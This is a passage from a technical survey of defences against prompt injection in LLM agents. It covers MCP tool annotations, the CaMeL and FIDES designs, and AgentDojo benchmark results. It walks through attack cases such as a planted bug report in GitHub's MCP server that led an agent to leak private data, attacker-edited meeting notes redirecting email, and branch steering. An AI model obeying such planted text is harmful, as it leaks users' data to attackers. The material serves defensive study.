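Reasoning also seems to matter. Gros and Gleave reran the maths attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with a medium amount of reasoning. Attack success fell from 97% to 27% in ToolWrapped and from 75% to 25% in UserSys, leaving the two layouts about equal. With the warning, attacks succeeded slightly less often in the tool layout (8%) than in SystemDistrust (10%). But the rerun covered only one model and one task, and it reused texts that the attackers had developed against the model without reasoning. A new search might find more effective ones. Still, many agents reason before they act, and for them the rerun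 may be a better guide than the main results.

An earlier test suggested the opposite. According to Gros and Gleave, the developers of a defence called SecAlign put untrusted data in the output of a dummy tool, and a simple attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded only 1% of the time. That test did not involve judging or a search for better attacks. The tool role may well protect a model against crude orders but still make it more likely to believe a well-chosen claim.

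The researchers also note that they tested only three tasks and one style of mock tool, with a modest search budget. A closer imitation of how a real agent reads files might give different results. They recommend that developers test their own systems for the problem.

### Style and role tags

Moving text into a tool result can make a model treat it more cautiously only if the model detects the tag. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, measures how well four models detect it. The researchers put identical passages of web text inside five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Since only the tag varied, the classifier could only learn the tag's effect.

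They then took 200 real conversations and moved the users' messages into tool tags. If the models went by the tags, the classifier should have identified these messages as tool output. Instead, it gave them an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, depending on the model, and never more than 20% of being tool output.

How strongly a planted command registered as user text was related to whether agents followed it. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file, keeping the command the same and varying the text around it. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most.

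Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell conclude that models that do well on prompt injection benchmarks have mostly memorised what attacks look like. That is a reason to be careful with the 100% score on OpenAI's internal test, which uses a fixed set of attacks. The paid attackers in the *IH-Challenge* study could adapt to the model, so their lower success rate is better evidence that the training helped.

These findings explain why the tool role gives little protection, but not why it would make attacks more successful. If models barely noticed the tag, the mock tool call should have made no difference. Something else about the tool layout must have raised attack success, whether a habit of believing tools or the position of the text. The two studies also have no models in common, and this one tested four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

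### Changing only the stated source

Developers can also describe a source in words. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tests whether such descriptions affect what an agent does. In its running example, a user asks an email agent to send a contract to Alice. The agent has a trusted directory entry with her address, an outdated memory, and an untrusted note that names other recipients.

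The audit covers 450 such tasks and several families of open models. In the main test, the researchers added one statement to the agent's context and varied only whether its source was described as trusted and current or as untrusted and external. Changing the description altered the agent's choice of tool or argument in 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with the correct action, and in 1.7% of cases where it supported that action.

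These effects are small, but the context always included enough valid evidence to settle the right action, so the description had little room to matter. A changed action was also not necessarily a wrong one. The effect is clearer in the models' internal scores, where a competing statement reduced support for the correct action more when the description called it trusted. The models therefore responded to the description in the right direction, which the mock tool call did not achieve in most cases. However, descriptions do not always work, as Bronder found when marking a record as unchecked.

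A second test removed a piece of valid evidence, such as Alice's directory entry. In 2.4% of comparisons, the agent answered correctly with everything present, incorrectly without the valid evidence, and correctly again when the researchers also removed the unauthorised material. The tasks are artificial, so this figure does not estimate how often real agents fail. But it suggests that an agent with an old address in its memory can pass every test while the directory lookup works, then use that address when the lookup fails.

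## The Model Context Protocol: labels that the tool's own server supplies

A developer must know something about a source before telling a model how far to trust it. This is easy when the developer wrote the tool. But many agents now use tools that other organisations run, and the developer may know little about these tools beyond what those organisations have declared.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect such tools. Its official specification describes it as an open protocol that links language model applications to outside data and tools. Anthropic created MCP and announced in 2025 that it was donating the protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, according to *21 posts tagged mcp*, an index of the project's blog. By July 2026, the MCP team was reporting close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software libraries (Model Context Protocol,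 2026).

MCP lets a server label its tools, and a pending proposal would let it label each result too. In both cases, the label comes from the same server that supplies the data.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop, and the agent runs inside it. A server is a program that offers tools, and it may belong to a different company. The client is the part of the host that connects to a server. It fetches the server's list of tools, passes on the model's tool calls and brings back the results. People often say "client" when they mean the whole host.

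The specification uses "must" for strict requirements and "should" for those a developer may set aside for a good reason. The Model Context Protocol's rules for tools divide the work like this:

| Stage | Servers must | Clients should |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool runs | Validate the inputs, control access and limit how often the tool runs | Show the inputs to the user and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations |
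| After the tool runs | Sanitise the output | Validate the result before passing it to the model, and log the call |

The application should also make clear which tools the model can use, and a person should always be able to refuse a call. These are all recommendations. Because the user decides before the call runs, they can judge only the request. Someone who approves a web search, for example, has not yet seen the text it will return.

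The protocol requires servers to sanitise outputs but does not define sanitising. A server can strip out characters that would break another program, but nobody has a reliable way to strip instructions out of ordinary prose. Validation is more precise. A server can publish an output schema, which specifies the form of its results, and the client should check results against it. In the refund example, a schema that required the refund period to be a whole number of days would accept both 30 and 90.

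The newest revision of the specification is dated 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to tool annotations, but the revision makes two changes related to consent and provenance. When a server needs a user's confirmation partway through a call, it now returns an interim result with its question, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Servers should also identify themselves in every result. This helps with record-keeping, but the server writes the identification itself, and it doesn't show who wrote the text the server passes on.

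Metere (2026) argues in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that MCP standardises messages but not trust. The host reads a list of tools that the server itself declares, and the protocol does not specify which servers the host may use or how sensitive the data it sends them may be. Metere proposes an extension that controls which servers a host admits.

### The four annotations

Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach annotations to each tool it offers. These are a display title and four true-or-false values.

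| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | What a client might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, rather than only add to it | True | Show a warning if true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure if true |
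| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties rather than a closed set of data | True | Examine the output for untrusted content if true |

If a server provides no annotations, the client should assume by default that the tool can change and destroy things, is unsafe to repeat, and reaches the outside world. The Model Context Protocol team reports in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) that many servers ship without annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

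The first three annotations mostly help the client decide whether to ask the user before calling a tool. Only openWorldHint concerns what the output might contain. Its meaning depends on where the server runs, because "outside" could mean beyond the company network or beyond the user's own computer.

Clients must treat all annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This rule was a compromise. When the annotations were first proposed, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the title. The specification instead calls them all hints and lets each client decide how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, from its Java library documentation, is closer to Hosmer's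 view, advising clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

The client therefore has to decide which servers to trust. A company that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to trust their annotations, while someone who installs an unknown server from the internet has almost none. According to the MCP team, most clients don't make this distinction and treat any installed server as trusted.

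### Trusted tools that return a stranger's text

An annotation describes a tool, but a single result can contain text from several sources, like the booking record with the airline's fare and the passenger's comment. If the server sets openWorldHint to true, the client has reason to suspect the fare as well as the comment, and if it sets the hint to false, the comment gets the same standing as the fare. Neither setting would be dishonest, but neither does much to help the client treat the comment differently from the fare.

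*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, demonstrates a possible consequence. GitHub, the code-hosting service, offers an official MCP server that lets an agent read and write a user's projects. In the demonstration, the user had several private projects and a public one, where anyone could post a bug report. An attacker posted a report containing instructions for agents. When the user asked the agent to look at the open reports, it read the attacker's text, fetched information from the private projects, and published it in the public one. The leaked details included the user's salary and plans to move abroad.

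Accurate annotations would probably have made little difference. Listing bug reports and reading private files are both read-only, and proposing a change to a public project adds something without destroying anything. The danger came from combining these actions. The MCP team makes a similar point about Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Users mix tools from several servers, so the risk depends on all the tools in a session, and an annotation on one tool can't capture it.

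The researchers called the problem architectural rather than a flaw in GitHub's server code, and said it has to be addressed at the level of the agent system because GitHub could not fix it alone by changing the server. They also argued that better model training would not be enough, since their attack worked on Claude 4 Opus, a recent model at the time. This puts most of the responsibility on whoever builds or configures the host. Invariant Labs sells security software for that layer, so it had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its description of the attack supports it, because every tool worked as intended.

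The user had a chance to stop the attack, because Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default. The researchers observe that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that approval protects users only if they check the details every time, which becomes a burden in heavy use. It also reports a suggestion to show the agent only text from people who already have permission to change the project. This would filter text by author, which the annotations cannot do, but it would also hide useful bug reports written by anyone else.

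### SEP-1913: labels on each result

MCP changes through Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs. SEP-1913, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would move labels from the tool to the data. Morrow's summary of it appears in the discussion of a companion proposal by SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*. A server could put five marks on a result:

- sensitiveHint, for how sensitive the data is;
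- privateHint, for data that is not public;
- openWorldHint, for data from outside sources;
- maliciousActivityHint, for signs of an attack;
- attribution, for where the data came from.

Each item in a list of search results could have its own marks, so the GitHub server could mark a stranger's bug report differently from one by the project's owner. Requests would also carry marks, which could give a server some information about the data behind a call.

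The proposal also includes rules for propagation, which fix how the marks on each result affect the rest of the session. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post from March summarises three of them. Let s, h and a be the sensitivity, any one of the true-or-false hints, and the attribution on the nth result, and let S, H and A be the corresponding marks on the session. Then:

- Sₙ = max(Sₙ₋₁, sₙ), so sensitivity can rise but never fall;
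- Hₙ = Hₙ₋₁ or hₙ, so a hint stays true once any result has made it true;
- Aₙ = Aₙ₋₁ ∪ aₙ, so the list of sources only grows.

In the GitHub attack, reading the stranger's bug report would set the session's openWorldHint to true. Reading the private files would then set privateHint to true and raise the sensitivity. When the agent tried to publish something, the client could detect that the session held both private data and outside text, and block the call or ask the user. The client would not need to recognise the attack, which the researchers found many off-the-shelf detectors failed to do.

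Under these rules, an agent that has read one private file and one web page keeps both marks until the session ends, even if its next task involves neither. A cautious client would then ask for approval repeatedly, and frequent requests lead people to choose "Always Allow". The growing list of sources records everything that has entered the session, but not which source supports a particular sentence. Wang and colleagues draw this distinction between influence and support.

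The July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, so each request is now independent. This makes the host's role more important, because the host still holds the conversation and would have to keep the running marks there and attach them to requests.

### Competing proposals and current status

Several other proposals compete with SEP-1913. SEP-1984 would add a broader set of annotations for company governance and the user interface. Three smaller proposals would add one annotation each (unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint). The March post also describes egressHint, for tools that can send data out. openWorldHint currently covers both reading a web page and emailing a stranger, and egressHint would separate these two risks.

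Morrow's companion proposal, SEP-1862, addresses a different weakness of fixed annotations. A file-management tool that can both read and delete files must be labeled destructive, so the client asks for confirmation even when the call would only read a file. Under SEP-1862, the client would first send the server the intended arguments and get back annotations for that call. These annotations would be more precise but no more trustworthy, because the server would still write them.

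SEP-1913 is still not part of MCP. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed it as a draft on 20 April 2026, and the July revision did not include it. The group behind the charter, led by Morrow and Reichel, can only make recommendations. The charter's open questions still include whether tool responses should have such annotations at all.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of 22 August suggests that progress will be slow. Trust and sensitivity labels are not among its stated deliverables for the next six to twelve months, and proposals outside its priority areas face a longer wait and a higher standard for acceptance. The roadmap does mention the existing annotations for results, which cover intended audience, priority and time of last modification. Most developers have not adopted the audience and priority annotations, and the maintainers may deprecate them,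 which is a discouraging precedent for adding five more.

In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, Kapil Sharma of Microsoft (writing as kapil8811) submitted an experimental library with the propagation rules and a policy engine, which checks each call against a set of rules. Its examples include a medical clinic's server with eight annotated tools and a test of whether several agents working together leak data. As of April 2026, the project had not accepted the library.

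### WebMCP

WebMCP is a related draft standard from the W3C, the web's main standards body, that lets a web page offer tools directly to an agent in the visitor's browser. For example, a shop's page could offer a tool that returns product reviews. Google Chrome supports it on a trial basis.

Chrome's security guidance, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, warns about two ways to hijack an agent. A hostile site can hide instructions in a tool's name or description, and a legitimate site can return a user's comment that contains instructions. For the second case, Chrome provides an annotation called untrustedContentHint, which sites should consider adding to any tool that returns user-generated content or external data. Sites can also mark a tool as read-only and limit which other sites may use it.

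This annotation is clearer than MCP's openWorldHint because it describes the content of the output, not how far the tool reaches. But like MCP's current annotations, it applies to the whole tool. If the shop's tool returns the shop's own price along with customers' reviews, the mark covers both. MCP also treats a missing openWorldHint as a warning, whereas Chrome asks the site to add its warning. If the developer forgets, the agent gets no warning, and it would have to treat all unmarked tools as suspect to make up for this.

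Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, propose that the browser should assign the label instead of the site. When a script on the page registers a tool, the browser gives the script a credential that other scripts cannot forge, and only its holder can replace or remove the tool. The browser then watches what the tool does and places it in one of three tiers:

- Green tools have a verified origin and behave as declared, and the agent can use them directly.
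- Yellow tools have a verified origin but declare that they change something in their local environment, so they get a light check.
- Red tools have no valid origin or have broken their declaration, and the system isolates or blocks them.

If a tool is labeled read-only but sends data over the network while running, it immediately drops to Red. A quarantined model, which can read text but cannot call tools, inspects suspicious material before the main agent sees it.

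In tests, the system stopped every attempt to remove or overwrite another script's tool, all of which had succeeded without it. It also blocked all 80 attacks in tool descriptions and 78 of 80 in tool results. The other two succeeded because a malicious tool name led the agent to call the tool before the inspection had finished.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness, which is that the origin check can't distinguish a shop's own code from the advertising and analytics scripts it loads. Browsers identify scripts by origin, roughly the site's address, and all of these scripts share one. Each gets a valid credential as soon as it registers a tool, so the check never rejects a hostile one. An advertiser's tool that does only what it declares could therefore get the same Green label as the shop's own. Monitoring a tool's behaviour can reveal that it does something other than what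 it declares, but can't detect false statements in the text it returns.

### Dishonest servers

A dishonest server can falsify any label it supplies. The MCP team accepts this, and notes that a server can mark a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. SEP-1913 would give such a server more labels to falsify. The usual defense of these labels is that a policy engine can still use the ones from honest servers, provided that it also checks other signals.

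A false label does more harm when it lowers a client's caution than when it raises it. A server can avoid a confirmation prompt by falsely setting readOnlyHint, but it gains very little by falsely setting untrustedContentHint. A client can therefore accept warnings from any server and accept reassurance only from servers it has reason to trust. A hostile server could still abuse this policy by marking everything as dangerous and wearing the user down with prompts.

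SEP-1913's propagation rules fit this approach well because a new mark can never lower the session's level, so a dishonest server cannot erase the privateHint that an honest server's data has already set. A dishonest server can still leave its own output unmarked, but the client can treat everything from an unknown server as untrusted and so stop relying on that server's labels. FIDES, covered later, goes further and has the agent's own framework assign and enforce the labels.

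The reply is strongest in cases like the GitHub attack, where the server is honest but passes on an attacker's text. GitHub has records of which projects are private and who wrote each bug report, while the host would have to infer both. Invariant Labs recommended limiting the agent to one project per session, which requires no labels. This rule would have stopped the attack, but it also stops an agent from comparing two public projects. With reliable privacy labels, a policy engine could allow the comparison and still block the leak.

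In March 2026, the MCP team knew of no client that let users filter tools by annotation or that showed annotations in its approval prompts. The nearest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on. The team advises developers to use annotations to improve the user's experience and to rely on firmer controls, such as sandboxes and limits on network access, for guarantees.

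### Results written by a model

None of the five marks in SEP-1913's summary indicates that a model wrote the result. A server could perhaps name a model under attribution, but the summary has no instruction to do so. The server could also put this information in MCP's _meta field, which accepts any key a developer invents. The MCP team recommends this for trying out an idea before proposing it, but ordinary clients will ignore a key they don't recognise.

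MCP's sampling feature used to give the host an indirect clue that a tool result might contain model-written text. It let a server request text from the client's own model. The host could therefore detect that a model had been involved, but not whether the model's text ended up in the result. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* now marks the feature as deprecated and tells developers to have their servers call a model provider directly. Those calls are not visible to the host.

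In the refund example, an honest server for the web tool could fill in every proposed mark correctly. The data came from outside, was neither private nor sensitive, showed no sign of an attack, and had the airline's website as its source. A policy engine would block nothing, because the assistant is only answering a question, and the customer would be told "90 days". The customer would get the same answer if the airline offered the summariser as a WebMCP tool on its own site. Chrome's advice might not even call for untrustedContentHint there, since the refund page is neither user-generated nor from elsewhere.

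## CaMeL: a second model that reads tool results but cannot act

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the next action. That model plans the work without seeing any tool results, and a second model reads the results but cannot call tools. By contrast, a model trained to rank its sources or given labels by a server still reads untrusted text before choosing an action. In tests, CaMeL agents resist nearly all planted instructions, but they finish fewer tasks and can still act on a wrong number.

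### Willison's two models

The idea of splitting the work between two models comes from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools. A quarantined model reads anything an outsider might have written. It has no tools, and the developer should expect it to misbehave at any moment. The controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between the two models.

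Suppose a user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model sends the controller commands to fetch the email, store it as $VAR1, and have the quarantined model summarise it. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and sends the privileged model only a notice that the summary is ready. The privileged model then sends a command to display $VAR2, and the controller shows it to the user. An instruction hidden in the email can distort the summary, but it never reaches a model that can act on it.

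Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that its answer is on the list and safely pass it on.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also use a summary to persuade the user to paste private data into a website.

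The CaMeL paper identified another gap, which Willison (2025) recounts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document Bob requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. The privileged model plans the task correctly, but the quarantined model has to read the address from the notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows its plan and sends the document to the attacker.

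*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly concludes from a formal analysis that, in the plain two-model design, planted text cannot add a tool call but can get the quarantined model to quote private notes in a reply that the plan then sends.

### How CaMeL carries out a request

Edoardo Debenedetti and his co-authors presented CaMeL in 2025. It keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts, which work together as follows.

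1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of the Python programming language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The privileged model does not see what they return.
3. When the program needs a fact from a piece of text, it calls the quarantined model with a question and the type of answer it will accept, such as a number or an email address.
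4. The interpreter attaches tags to each value, recording its sources and who may read it. A value made from other values also carries their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the relevant policy. This is a short piece of code that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and then allows or denies the call.

In the example with Bob, the tags show that the address came from the meeting notes. A policy might let the agent email known addresses freely but require it to ask the user about any others. The user would then have a chance to notice the attacker's address.

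The fixed program keeps the agent's tool calls within a plan based only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. The tags and policies restrict which data may go into the tool calls.

CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted, and the privileged model reads them before it writes the program. CaMeL's guarantee therefore doesn't cover a hostile MCP server that hides an instruction in a tool's description.

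The quarantined model has the easier task, so it can be smaller and cheaper. Willison points out that it could run on the user's computer, which would keep private tool results from the company that runs the privileged model. But a weaker model may also make more mistakes, and a small model's misreading causes the problem in the refund example.

### The refund example as a program

For the travel company's assistant, the privileged model might write something like this:

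```
page   = fetch_page(airline_refund_page)
limit  = quarantined_model(
           "Within how many days of booking can a customer get a refund?",
           page, answer_type = whole_number)
booked = look_up_booking(customer).date

if days_since(booked) <= limit:
    reply("You can still get a refund.")
else:
    reply("The refund period has ended.")
```

Suppose an attacker adds a line to the airline's page that tells AI assistants to email the customer's booking to an outside address. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can't send email, and the interpreter accepts only a whole number from it. The page can't add a step to the program either, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the interpreter fetched the page.

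The number still determines which reply the customer gets. She booked 49 days ago, so the correct limit of 30 days leads to the second reply, while the mistaken limit of 90 leads to the first. The interpreter accepts 90 because it is a valid whole number. Its tags correctly show that it came from a public page on the airline's website, so a policy against leaking private data would not block the reply.

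*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) states that the two-model design fixes which calls can run and under what conditions, but does not protect the values in those calls and conditions. The paper uses "branch steering" to mean attacks that feed the agent false information to push it down a path already in its program. Nobody is attacking the travel company, but the quarantined model's mistake has the same effect.

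A company could write a policy that forbids the assistant from basing any statement about refunds on the quarantined model's answers. The assistant would then need a person's approval each time a customer asked this question, which would remove much of the benefit of having an assistant.

### What AgentDojo measures

Most of the evidence on CaMeL comes from the benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file. In the attack cases, the data the agent reads includes an attacker's instruction, such as to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The original version had 629 cases that each paired a user task with an attacker's goal, and a later version has 949.

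The benchmark measures the share of tasks an agent solves without an attack, the share it solves during one, and the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Ordinary code computes the scores by checking the agent's answer and changes to the simulated environment, such as whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because a planted instruction might fool it too.

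AgentDojo therefore mainly tests whether an agent follows instructions an attacker has planted in tool results. If the agent misreads a number without helping the attacker, that counts as a failed task, not a successful attack.

### Results with and without CaMeL

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) lists CaMeL's published figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o beside their own test of GPT-4o without a defence. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports results from running CaMeL's released code, with some adaptation, on the whole benchmark. For *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands ran only the 16 banking tasks, three times each with CaMeL's policy checks off and then three times each with them on.

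| Source | Setup | Tasks solved without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | GPT-4o, no defence | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, from published results | GPT-4o, CaMeL | 53.6% | 0% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL, adapted | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2, CaMeL without policy checks, banking only | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2, CaMeL with policy checks, banking only | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |

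CaMeL stops almost all of the benchmark's attacks in all of these results, but the number of tasks it can still do varies widely. The gap between 83.0% and 53.6% is only a rough guide because the figures come from different teams' runs. All three teams were also comparing CaMeL with a defence of their own, and may not have set CaMeL up as carefully as its designers would. The banking sample is small, so the 37.5% has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points either way.

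Garby and colleagues also looked at which part of the design stops which attacks. In 97 of the 144 banking pairs, the attack needs a tool call that a program for the user's task would never contain. For example, a program that summarises recent transactions has no step for sending money. The fixed program should stop these attacks without any tags. In the other 47 pairs, the program could already contain the tool calls the attack needs, so the agent depends more on its policies to stop the attack.

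The only successful attack on GPT-5.2 was in the supposedly easier group. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any tool call the file named, which gave control back to whoever wrote the file.

A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is now weaker evidence that a defense works. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a simple filter that uses a model to remove suspicious instructions from tool results before the agent reads them. With GPT-4o, the filter also reduced successful attacks to 0%, and the agent still solved 74.1% of the tasks. The researchers argue that the benchmark's attacks are too weak and some of its metrics are flawed. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. They caution that stronger attacks, adapted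 to the target, have had some success against every frontier model in a large test.

CaMeL's design is the better argument for it, because the program is already written when the agent reads a web page, and no rewording of the page can add a step. A filter or a trained model has to recognise each new attack, and an attacker can keep rewording until one gets through.

### The costs

Some tasks fail because the privileged model has to write code for data it has not seen. An ordinary agent can infer the structure of a tool's output by reading it, but a CaMeL agent needs to know the structure in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add full return formats to the tool descriptions. This is a modest, one-time job for a known set of tools, but it would be harder for an agent that connects to unfamiliar MCP servers.

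The policies block other tasks. In the banking tests, several users ask the agent to make a payment using details in a file. The file is untrusted and payments require trusted details, so a strict policy blocks the payment the user requested.

CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a faster alternative, found that CaMeL took an average of 81.7 seconds per task on 200 AgentDojo cases, compared with 6.31 seconds without a defence. *ToolFence* attributes the delay to repeated model calls as CaMeL writes and revises its programs. The CaMeL paper reports that the system uses 2.82 times the usual number of input tokens and 2.73 times the usual number of output tokens.

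Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he struggles with access rules himself and is nervous about asking ordinary users to think about them. Overcautious policies bring back the constant approval requests that users stop reading.

Tasks are especially difficult for CaMeL when the next step depends on the content of a tool result. The program can contain branches for results the privileged model expects, as in the refund example. But if a user asks a coding agent to install a project by following its README, the steps are in the file, and the privileged model can't read it. OpenAI's rules let a model follow such a file when the user clearly wants that. CaMeL doesn't make that judgement, because it treats the file as data.

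The protection also depends on the interpreter working correctly, and Garby and colleagues found several leaks. In one, a program sets a variable to "true" and changes it to "false" only if the customer's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays "true" and gets no privacy tag, so anyone who learns its value also learns that the balance is high. Another flaw removed the untrusted mark from a value when the program inserted it into a longer text.

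### Attempts to ease the limits

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, which first practises its program on artificial data. The privileged model can learn from error messages during practice without seeing anything an outsider wrote. The program may also explicitly endorse a particular untrusted value, which lets the agent use it where a policy requires trusted data. The model has to write these exceptions into the program before it sees any real data, so a planted instruction can't lead it to add one.

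With GPT-5.2 and its checks on, Randori solved 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL. Across three models, the attacker succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a false one in the same file. The CaMeL paper reports that a similar attack succeeded in its own evaluation and treats it as outside what the system is meant to prevent.

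CaMeLoT, the system from Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it runs. In one example, a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program has no approval step, CaMeL detects this only when it reaches the disconnection, perhaps after a long, resource-intensive analysis. CaMeLoT detects the problem at the start and prompts the privileged model to repair the program. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to make the check possible, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

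CaMeLoT also records which values a model wrote. It ranks fixed text in the program as the most trustworthy, followed by the user's values, the output of untrusted tools, and then the quarantined model's answers. This treats a model's reading of a web page as less trustworthy than the page itself, which would be the right order in the refund example. Under one sample rule, the program must confirm a computer's name before disconnecting the machine if the name came from the quarantined model. A travel company could require a second check of the refund period in the same way. CaMeLoT could verify that the program contains this check, but not that the check will find the right number.

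Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for many possible situations, such as a cookie notice that may or may not appear. Its programs contain about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the agents kept up to 57% of the performance that frontier models reach without these restrictions.

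The extra branches give attackers more ways to steer the agent. In one attack, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice, and the agent clicks on it because its program includes a branch for handling cookie notices. Policies do little to prevent this, because the same click can close a notice or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three agents, all running CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The orchestrator copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent's privileged model treated the planted text as a request from its user and added the email to its program. Anthropic's rules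 for Claude leave a similar gap when an orchestrator copies text from one subagent into its instructions to another.

In the proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, the orchestrator sends its instructions separately from any data from tools, and the receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instructions. On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

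Better models may reduce the loss of useful work, because they can write better programs. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without policies, so the figures leave out the drop that policies cause, which halved CaMeL's score on the banking tasks. Even a more capable model can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

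### Use in products

Google has built part of this idea into Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, and cites both the two-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations. Google Cloud presents the critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature.

Unlike CaMeL, which isolates the model that plans actions, Chrome isolates the critic, a model that checks them. Chrome's planning model reads web pages and decides what to do next, so a page can still influence its choices. The critic sees only a description of each proposed action, not the page's unfiltered content, and rejects actions that do not serve the user's goal. This design lets the agent respond to unexpected pages, which is difficult with CaMeL, but the protection depends on a model's judgement of each action. Parker therefore describes the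 critic as one of several layers, alongside limits on which sites the agent may use and requests for confirmation before a purchase.

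## FIDES: labels that follow data through a model's output

A CaMeL agent plans its work before it reads anything, so it struggles with tasks whose steps depend on what it finds. FIDES, a design from Microsoft, lets the agent choose each step after seeing earlier results, as an ordinary agent does. For security, it labels every piece of data with how trustworthy its source is and who may see it. Before each tool call, a program outside the model checks these labels and allows or blocks the call.

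The technique, information flow control, is much older than language models. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of it in 1976.

### Two labels and how they combine

The integrity label records how much to trust a piece of data, and the confidentiality label records who may see it. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or private. A web page is usually public and untrusted, a company's own sales figures are private and trusted, and an email from a stranger is private and untrusted.

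New data takes the most restrictive value among its inputs. It is private if any input is private, because a report that quotes one secret figure reveals that figure even if the rest of the text is public. It is untrusted if any input is untrusted, because whoever wrote that input may have influenced the result.

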